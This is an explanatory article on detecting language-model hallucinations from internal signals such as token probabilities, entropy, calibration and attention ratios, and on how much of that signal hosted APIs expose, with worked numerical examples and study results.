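# Detecting Language Model Hallucinations from Internal Signals, and Using Those Signals in Hosted APIs

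## What is a hallucination, and what can be read inside a model as it answers?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A hallucination is a statement in its output that is false or that the supplied source text does not support. Hallucinations usually read as smoothly as correct statements, so they are hard to spot from the wording alone. At each step, the model also computes probabilities for the possible next words, weights on the earlier text, and long lists of intermediate numbers. Researchers build detectors that turn these internal signals into an uncertainty score for each word, claim or answer. A higher score means an error is more likely.

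Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% reserved it for confident or plausible errors. Under a looser definition, a test may count "I don't know" as a hallucination, even though that answer makes no false claim about the subject.

### False, or merely unsupported

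A factual error is a claim that conflicts with facts about the world. One benchmark in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes the answer that 19 EU countries use the euro, while the annotators give 20. (The number is now 21, since Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026.) Another answer lists a nonexistent "chromoflare device" among the great inventions of the twentieth century.

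An unfaithful statement contradicts a document in the prompt or adds something the document doesn't support. In one news report from the same benchmark, it is not yet known which militant group the attackers belonged to. An answer that named the group would be unfaithful even if the name later turned out to be right. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) define factuality as agreement with world knowledge at a given date, and faithfulness as support from the supplied or retrieved text. Under these definitions, a statement can also be faithful but false if the document is wrong.

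A detector for unfaithful statements can be close to useless on factual errors. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) tested a range of detectors on encyclopedia questions with and without an accompanying document. It reports AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. LettuceDetect, a small model that compares an answer with its source, reached 0.97 when the document agreed with the generating model's training and 0.94 when the document contradicted that training. Without a document to compare against, its AUROC fell to 0.31, meaning it tended to score right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. The best AUROC without a document was 0.72, achieved by a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states.

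A detector can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a plausible claim that the document does not support. Suppose a contract does not mention a notice period, but the model's summary gives thirty days. Because that period is common in contracts, the model may assign it a high probability, and a detector that measures uncertainty will then find little uncertainty. Ridder and colleagues also built a test from Wikipedia facts too recent for the models to have learned, with support judged only against the document. The same probe, trained mainly on world facts, scored 0.70 at identifying unsupported tokens, compared with 0.93 for a detector they had trained on this kind of data. This evidence is less clear, because detectors often lose accuracy on any unfamiliar data set.

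### One short answer, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the signals come from fixed points in their computation. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model has so far written "The capital of Australia is".

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives these tokens instead of individual letters, which is enough to cause some errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

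Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds a correction to every vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta that many detection studies use, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers. At first, the hidden state for "is" encodes little more than the word itself. By the later layers, it has to carry information about Australia and capitals, because the model predicts the next token from it.

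Attention moves this information between tokens. Each layer has multiple attention heads (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). For the current token, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector from every token so far, and a closer match gives a higher score. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The head uses the weights to mix information from the tokens, so a weight of 0.7 on "Australia" means that 70% of the mixture comes from that token. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, which completes the layer.

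After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state for "is" by a large matrix. The product contains one logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 of them in Llama 3.1. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For illustration, suppose that only three tokens matter:

| Next token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 | 148.4 | 0.705 | −0.35 |
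| Sydney | 4 | 54.6 | 0.260 | −1.35 |
| Melbourne | 2 | 7.4 | 0.035 | −3.35 |

A token's logprob is the natural logarithm of its probability, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and more negative the less likely the token is.

Everything up to this point is a single forward pass. The software now picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, here Canberra. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one run in four would output Sydney. The software adds the chosen token to the text and starts the next pass. The model computes the hidden state and attention weights behind the prediction before the software picks a token, so a detector can in principle flag an error before the wrong word appears.

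### Who can see which signal

Many developers use a model through a hosted API, a service that runs the model on the provider's machines and returns only what the provider chooses. At the lowest level of access, the developer receives only text, and must judge the wording or ask again and compare the answers. At the next level, the service also returns logprobs for the output tokens, and sometimes for a few of the most likely alternatives at each position. In the example, a developer would see −0.35 for Canberra and perhaps −1.35 for Sydney. Full access covers every logit, attention weight and hidden state, and requires control of the machine that runs the model. The provider has that control, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public.

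Research papers usually label methods "black-box" or "white-box", but they use the labels inconsistently. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) classifies methods that use only output logits as black-box, while Ridder and colleagues classify perplexity, a score computed from token probabilities, as white-box. Checking which numbers a method needs is safer than relying on its label.

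### Why models produce confident errors

Some of the explanation lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. They do so by using the model as a classifier. Take a test set that is half valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half random plausible errors. Call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

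error rate of the model's output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text. It should be small after pretraining.

The factor of 2 arises because each possible error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test set, while an error above the threshold makes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output, at least twice as much. For valid statements below the threshold, the argument depends on δ. If δ is small, the model must assign the region below the threshold about as much probability as the training text does. The valid statements there can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

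A person's birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern helps a model tell them apart. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

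A model could still avoid the error by declining to answer, and later stages of training could teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that models abstain too rarely because of how benchmarks are scored. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the work, adds an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

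The claim about scoring is weaker than the theorem. In an experiment with four leading models, the 2026 paper added a step that withheld an answer when two attempts disagreed. This step lowered plain accuracy but raised the score when the prompt stated a penalty for errors, so which method looks better depends on the scoring rule. The experiment does not show how a model would behave after training under the new rule.

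### Missing facts and learned falsehoods

The theorem assumes error-free training text, but real training text contains many errors. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, could not represent such errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it defines a "fact" as anything the training distribution contains, so a model that repeated a popular myth would count as correct.

The difference matters for detection because only some errors come with uncertainty that a detector can measure. A model that never saw a person's birthday in training should spread its probability over many dates. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A detector can measure this kind of disagreement. If a myth occurs thousands of times in the training text, however, the model assigns the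 wrong answer a high probability and gives it every time. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) warns that errors from false stored knowledge usually come with low uncertainty and escape methods like its own. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) limit their method to arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one.

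Low uncertainty does not prove that a model knows a fact, although in principle missing knowledge should show up as uncertainty and learned falsehoods should not. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated errors on questions that a model could otherwise answer correctly from errors on questions it consistently failed. To check this division, they altered the models' hidden states directly, a technique known as steering. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors where the knowledge was present and less than 8% where it was absent, which suggests that the division reflects a real difference. They found that models can put a high probability on a wrong answer even when they can produce the right one. They also describe confident errors where the knowledge is missing.

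Kim and colleagues measured how much this costs detectors. They put rephrased versions of each question to Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, and singled out the errors that survived every rewording without any expression of doubt. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", these persistent errors fell from 36% of all wrong answers to 4%. The ones that remained were harder to catch: seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 50% of them on average, up from 34%, with wide differences between detectors. Among these detectors, the ones that read internal states did best on persistent errors, and the ones that relied on the wording did worst. The experiment covers two fairly small models, and it cannot tell a missing fact from a learned falsehood, since both stay wrong under every rewording. It does give a reason to look inside the model when the text sounds sure. (Kim and colleagues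 call the persistent errors "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use that word for nearly the opposite, errors that vary from run to run.)

### How to judge a detector

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks wrong answers above right ones. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

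Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing detector scores across benchmarks that label different things. In one of their examples, the same prediction about where an error lies scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotators marked characters, words, names or sentences, and on the metric used for each.

A system is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives a hundred answers 80% confidence, eighty of them should be right. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes a common summary of calibration, the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a system gives 60 answers 80% confidence and gets 48 right, a gap of zero, then gives another 40 answers 95% confidence and gets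 30 right, a gap of 0.20. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. Computing this error requires knowing which answers were right, so it can show that a system is overconfident but cannot flag an individual answer.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining can worsen a model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the match was good after pretraining and much worse after reinforcement learning.

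A detector can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. Read as probabilities of error, the five scores above average 0.42, close to the actual error rate of two in five. An application that withholds every answer scoring above 0.3 would stop both wrong answers and one right one. If all the scores were divided by ten, the ranking would be unchanged and the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the average predicted error would be 4% against an actual 40%, and the same application would withhold nothing. With enough checked answers, a developer can fix the calibration by mapping each score to the error rate observed at that score. This does not fix poor ranking. For example, a detector that gives all five answers a score of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated on this set, but its AUROC is 0.5.

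## How much do token probabilities reveal about errors?

Token probabilities are the easiest internal signal to obtain, because a model already computes them to write its answer. Researchers studied them before any other signal, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of the field, describes scores built on them as the usual baselines for newer methods. These scores do better than guessing on most tests, though sometimes only barely. They also become harder to interpret after post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

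### From token probabilities to one score

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in its answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90. A detector has to reduce these to a single number. The table shows four common ways to do it, with a second answer for comparison.

| Score | Formula for n tokens | 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logprob | (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n | −0.36 | −0.36 |
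| Perplexity | exp(−mean logprob) | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Probability of the whole answer | p₁ × … × pₙ | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Lowest token probability | min(p₁, …, pₙ) | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean logprob. A perplexity of 1.43 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.43 equally likely tokens.

Only the lowest probability distinguishes the two answers. The first has one low-probability token, which may well be the name or date that the user asked for, and averaging hides it. Averaging hides it even more in longer answers. Adding seven tokens with a probability of 0.99 each lowers the first answer's perplexity from 1.43 to 1.12, although the low-probability token hasn't changed. The lowest probability stays at 0.40, but a long answer nearly always contains an unlikely token, whether or not it contains an error. Multiplying the probabilities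 also penalises length, since a hundred tokens at 0.99 have a joint probability of only 0.37.

Entropy uses the whole distribution at a position, including the tokens that the software did not pick:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …), summed over the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example with Canberra at 0.705, Sydney at 0.260 and Melbourne at 0.035, the entropy is 1.03 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three tokens. If the model sampled Melbourne instead of Canberra, the logprob would be much lower, but the entropy would be the same.

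Software companies already recommend such scores to developers. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide to Google's Gemini models, Dong (2025) suggests using the average logprob to measure how well retrieved documents support an answer. In a demonstration on a fictional knowledge base, good retrieval scored better than poor retrieval or none. This is weak evidence that the average logprob measures support in general, since a common phrase such as the invented thirty-day notice period could still score well.

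### When a low probability is only a choice of words

A model can give a word a low probability without being unsure of the fact. Suppose a model writing a biography has reached "Her father was a", and its next-word probabilities are "doctor" 0.40, "Catholic" 0.30, "physician" 0.25 and "lawyer" 0.05. "Doctor" loses probability to "physician", which names the same job, and to "Catholic", because the biography could mention his religion first. Neither word makes it less likely that he was a doctor. Only the 0.05 on "lawyer" goes to a different answer about his job.

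Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, remove the two harmless kinds of uncertainty with a score called claim-conditioned probability:

CCP = (probability of words with the same meaning) / (probability of words that make the same kind of claim)

To compute the score, the method substitutes each of the ten most likely words at a position into the claim, and a small language-inference model compares each new version with the original. The score is the total probability of the words whose versions imply the original, divided by the total probability of the words whose versions either imply or contradict it. Words whose versions do neither are left out. In the example, the score for "doctor" is (0.40 + 0.25) / (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.05), or about 0.93. If the alternatives had been "lawyer" at 0.35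 and "teacher" at 0.25, the score would have equaled the word's own probability, 0.40.

A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its words' scores, with function words such as "the" scored as 1. If the other two words keep their probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 as scores, the correction lowers that uncertainty from 0.66 to 0.21.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability on model-written biographies of 100 famous people. They used GPT-4 to split the biographies into claims and a tool called FactScore to check each claim against Wikipedia. For four models writing in English, claim-conditioned probability reached an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the product of the raw probabilities and 0.53 to 0.61 for perplexity. FactScore's labels agreed with human labels only 77% of the time, which probably lowers all these figures. On 100 claims that people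 checked by hand, claim-conditioned probability reached 0.78, the raw product 0.67, and FactScore itself 0.72. That sample is too small to conclude that a model's uncertainty detects errors better than checking claims against Wikipedia does.

The weakest English result, 0.58, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest this was because OpenAI's API returned only five candidate tokens per position. That is probably not the whole explanation, because cutting the candidates from ten to five in a separate test lowered the score by only 0.02. The extra computation increased running time by 3% to 8%, not counting the time spent splitting the text into claims.

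### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Another way around the wording problem is to ask the model a yes-or-no question about its whole answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first let a model answer a question. They then show it the question and the proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to "(A)". Probability is no longer split between "doctor" and "physician", because the model would mark either one true with the same single token.

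When the prompt contained no worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, more so for short answers than for code or mathematics. For the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than answers in general.

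Errors in a model's own answers are hard to detect from token probabilities because the model already rates those answers as likely. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model did the sorting. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that assistants are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the same answer comes from the user, although the source has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

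In the biography test, P(True) reached only 0.53 to 0.61. Three of the four models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improves with size. But GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored 0.53. P(True) requires a second run of the model for every claim.

### Detectors that need only the top few logprobs

Exact entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and hosted services return far less. In 2025 OpenAI's API and Google's Vertex AI returned at most 20 candidates per position. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, compute the entropy from the top candidates alone and average it over the answer:

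entropy production rate = (1/n) × Σ (entropy of the top K candidates at each position)

Keeping only the top ten candidates loses little information. Across 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small, the median probability left outside the top ten was below 0.0001. Since the software sampled only from the top 50, the missing entropy at a position with that median value is at most about 0.002 bits. More probability falls outside the top ten at uncertain positions, which matter most for detection. Even so, Moslonka and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving at about eight to ten candidates.

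An average can still hide a single high-entropy token, so there is also a weighted version. For each candidate rank, ordered by probability, it takes the average and highest contributions to the entropy across the answer. A logistic regression learns a weight for each of these numbers from answers labelled right or wrong. The table gives AUROC ranges over four models, using 15 candidates. For comparison, it includes SelfCheckGPT, which generates ten further answers and checks whether they agree.

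| Test | Entropy production rate | Weighted version | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.75–0.81 | 0.82–0.86 | 0.70–0.81 |
| WebQuestions (web search questions) | 0.63–0.68 | 0.65–0.73 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Financial report, missing context | 0.73–0.91 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.64–0.80 |

Both versions scored lower on WebQuestions. The weighted version was trained only on TriviaQA, but that probably explains little of its drop, because the plain version needs no training and its scores fell almost as much.

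The models answered 50 questions about one 81-page financial report, with and without the relevant pages. The high scores on this test measure how well the detector identified answers written without those pages, which is slightly different from detecting errors because such answers are not always wrong.

Moslonka and colleagues tested only short answers, from models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. They report false alarms when a model merely had several ways to phrase a sentence, especially at the start of an answer. They also note that their score, like other uncertainty scores, can miss falsehoods the model learned in training. A related method, in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), uses the distribution of token entropies across the answer instead of the average that earlier methods used. It too can work from the top few probabilities.

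### What post-training does to calibration

Dong's guide also suggests accepting a classification only when the token's probability exceeds a threshold such as 90%. This works as intended only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Pretraining tends to improve calibration, but reinforcement learning can worsen it.

Suppose that 70% of the training texts that answer some question give answer A, and 30% give answer B. Let p be the model's probability for A. Pretraining minimises the average negative logprob, here −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. If reinforcement learning then rewards A in 70% of cases and B in the other 30%, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. According to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), training on example answers keeps probabilities close to the frequencies in the data, while reinforcement learning concentrates them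 on whatever earns the most reward.

The GPT-4 results mentioned earlier come from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which measured confidence as the model's probability for each answer letter, A to D. The pretrained and post-trained models did about equally well on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tried, so a loss of knowledge probably didn't cause the post-trained model's worse calibration.

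Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem a year earlier in an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They largely fixed it by raising the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, to 2.5. For a two-way choice, this changes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.86 and 0.14. The same temperature worked on three different tests, though the researchers warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no single temperature could correct.

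### Confidence stated in words

If the probabilities are unreliable, a developer can ask the model to state its confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared the stated confidence of five assistants with their own probabilities. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for its probabilities. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the errors were 0.068 and 0.140.

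On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4's stated confidence still had an error of 0.350. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, cut this to 0.198. Letting the model reason before stating its confidence did not help.

The comparison is weaker evidence about logprobs than it seems, because many of the services did not return token probabilities and Tian and colleagues had to estimate them from how often the same answer came up in ten samples. Better calibration also did not always mean better ranking. When they sorted GPT-4's trivia answers by confidence and measured accuracy as more answers were included, the sampled estimate scored slightly higher than the stated one (0.950 against 0.937, where higher is better). On science questions, Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than its sampled probabilities. These models are now several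 generations old, so the exact figures are out of date, but stated confidence remains an option where an API returns only text.

### Newer evidence, stage by stage

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 on open-weight models show more precisely where calibration fails. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Grouping by meaning avoids the wording problem. In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

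They attribute this to the training objective. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it was right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its training loss by shifting some probability away from its most likely answer. Pretraining should therefore remove such gaps, as long as the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left. They assume that pretraining finds these improvements, and the experiments support this assumption.

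Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, a version trained by direct preference optimisation to favour answers that raters prefer was badly calibrated. The pretrained model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pretrained models and their assistant versions 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers whose average token probability (the inverse of perplexity) was at least 0.95. These errors matter most to an application that uses a probability threshold, and the assistants made 10 to 35 times as many of them as the pretrained models. The exact multiples are doubtful because the paper's tables disagree. For Qwen3-8B, the count rises from 50 to 1,768 in one table and from 92 to 924 in another.

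Part of the increase came from the chat format. When the assistants received the questions as plain text, as the pretrained models had, they made fewer confident errors, but still 4 to 14 times as many as the pretrained models. The rest of the increase must come from changes to the models' parameters.

Huang and colleagues also followed one model, Llama 3.1 8B, through the public stages of the Tülu 3 training recipe. The last column of the table is the share of answers above the threshold that were wrong.

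| Stage | Right, at 0.95 or more | Wrong, at 0.95 or more | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% of questions | 0.3% | 4% |
| Training on example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference optimisation | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The number of confident errors grew nearly fourteenfold, mostly because the model was confident much more often. The share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled. If the probabilities were calibrated, this share would be no more than 5%, and only the pretrained model meets that standard. Training on example answers alone doubled the share, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found a milder effect in the Mistral family. The two studies used different measures and training data, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

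Poorly calibrated probabilities can still help detect errors. All four models in the entropy production rate tests were post-trained, and the scores still ranked wrong answers above right ones well enough for an AUROC of about 0.8 on trivia. But the threshold for flagging an answer has to be set using answers already checked for correctness. Post-training can also be designed to do less harm to calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as the reward, and improved calibration without losing accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

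### Why the answer looks certain after long reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the probability of the final answer then reveals very little about whether that answer is correct. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models. In 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, the token that gave the answer had a probability above 0.99. Yet the smallest model correctly answered only 67% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, one of the tests.

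To find out why, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different option on another question. In 92% to 100% of cases, the model's answer changed to match the borrowed reasoning, and the new answer again had a probability close to 1. The final token mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, which may be the wrong one.

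The laws of probability show where the uncertainty has gone:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning), summed over all possible chains of reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, an API that returns the logprob of the final token gives only the answer's probability given the one chain of reasoning that the model wrote. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains conclude "Canberra" and 40% conclude "Sydney", and that the model then assigns the chain's conclusion a probability of 0.99. The user sees 0.99 either way, although the model's overall probability for Canberra is about 0.6. To estimate the overall probability, a developer has to sample several chains or look for signs of uncertainty in the reasoning.

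Sampling does not guarantee calibration either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models became underconfident on grade-school mathematics when they reasoned before answering. The most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples.

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers cannot easily correct the final token's probability, because it rewards some of the model's own responses over others, and almost none of those responses express doubt at the end. Yaldiz and colleagues added a separate training term for that token, which pushes the probabilities of the answer options towards equality when the model's answer is wrong. On CommonsenseQA, this cut the smallest model's expected calibration error from 24% to 16% with no loss of accuracy. The two larger models also became better calibrated but lost between one and three percentage points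 of accuracy. All three models had at most 8 billion parameters and chose from fixed options, so the effect on larger models and free-form answers is unknown.

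## What do attention patterns show about unsupported statements?

Token probabilities measure how likely a model was to produce its words, but not where the words came from, so the invented thirty-day notice period can still have a high probability. Attention weights can help because, at every token, each head divides its attention between the source document and the text the model has already written. A detector can use these weights to measure how much the model drew on each. However, storing the weights for a long text takes a lot of memory.

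### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector on this idea. For every head in every layer, and for every new token, they compute:

lookback ratio = A(source) / (A(source) + A(own text))

A(source) is the head's average attention weight per token of the input, which includes the document. A(own text) is its average weight per token of the answer so far. *LEMON* (2026) specifies that the weights come from the position just before the new token, where the model predicts that token.

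Suppose the input has 100 tokens, the answer so far has 10, and a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the input and 0.2 on the answer. The average attention per token is 0.008 for the input and 0.020 for the answer, so the ratio of the input average to the sum of both averages is 0.29. If the head put half its attention on the input and half on the answer, the ratio would be 0.09. The ratio also depends on the answer's length. After another 40 tokens, the same 0.8 and 0.2 split would give a ratio of 0.67.

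Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a stretch of text and train a logistic regression on the results:

P(supported) = σ(w₁r₁ + … + w₁₀₂₄r₁₀₂₄ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

With just two heads, ratios of 0.29 and 0.60, weights of 5 and −3, and b = 1, the sum is 0.65 and the probability is 0.66. If the first ratio fell to 0.09, the probability would be 0.41.

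Some heads have negative weights in the trained classifier. For those heads, more attention to the model's own text is associated with supported statements, perhaps because these heads keep the answer consistent with itself. Using only the 100 heads with the most positive weights lowered the AUROC on a new task from 0.82–0.85 to 0.74–0.75. Low attention to the source is therefore only a partial explanation of hallucination.

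For training and testing, Llama 2 7B wrote 1,000 news summaries and answered 2,655 questions from documents, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages. The table compares the AUROC of Lookback Lens with that of a probe on hidden states and an entailment model, which checks whether one text implies another. "New task" means training on questions and testing on summaries, or the reverse. (The entailment model had its own training data.)

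| Detector | Marked passages, same task | Marked passages, new task | 8-token windows, same task | 8-token windows, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.89–0.91 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.66 |
| Probe on layer 28 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Entailment model | – | 0.59–0.77 | – | 0.57–0.62 |

The window results are more realistic because an application doesn't know in advance where the errors begin and end. In those results, the probe was clearly better on the task it was trained on, and Lookback Lens was better on a new task, though its score of 0.66 is not high. Even so, when Chuang and colleagues used Lookback Lens to choose among eight candidate continuations at a time, the share of faithful one-sentence summaries rose from 49% to 59%.

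Lookback Lens transferred less well in a broader test. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, trained it on all but one of their data sets and tested it on the one left out. They report the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers rises as a system withholds the most uncertain ones. A score of zero is no better than withholding answers at random, and 1 is the best possible. On Llama 3.1 8B, Lookback Lens averaged 0.50 when it was trained and tested on the same data set, and 0.17 when the test data set was left out of training. Some of the data sets have no source document, so Lookback Lens's attention ratio means something different on them. But its score also fell on news summaries, from 0.28 to zero, even though its training data included other summaries.

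Lookback Lens needs one or two thousand labelled examples, and these results suggest that they should come from the application's own task. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, incorrectly calls the method unsupervised.

### Copied text and stored knowledge

A model can attend to the right passage and still write something the passage doesn't support. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures separately how much of the source reaches the output and how much the model adds from what it learned in training.

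The source score uses copying heads, which tend to raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. For each of these heads, the method takes the 10% of document tokens with the highest attention weights and averages their last-layer hidden states. It then computes the cosine similarity between this average and the current token's last-layer hidden state. A low similarity means that either the head attended to the wrong passage or the model lost the information afterwards.

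The memory score uses the feed-forward networks, which earlier research links to stored facts. The method converts the hidden state just before and just after each network into next-token probabilities, as if the model stopped there. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. In later layers, a large divergence tends to go with hallucination. For each token:

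hallucination score = α × (sum of memory scores over selected layers) − β × (sum of source scores over copying heads)

The answer's score is the average over its tokens. A variant works on chunks of text instead of tokens.

Sun and colleagues tested both versions on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers that people checked against source documents. The better version reached an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, 0.82 for Llama 2 13B and 0.75 for Llama 3 8B. The best other method, which differed for each model, reached 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71. On a second collection, Dolly, the lead was larger for the two Llama 2 models, with 0.79 and 0.84 against 0.71 and 0.72 for the best other method. For Llama 3 8B, the better version reached 0.74 against 0.70.

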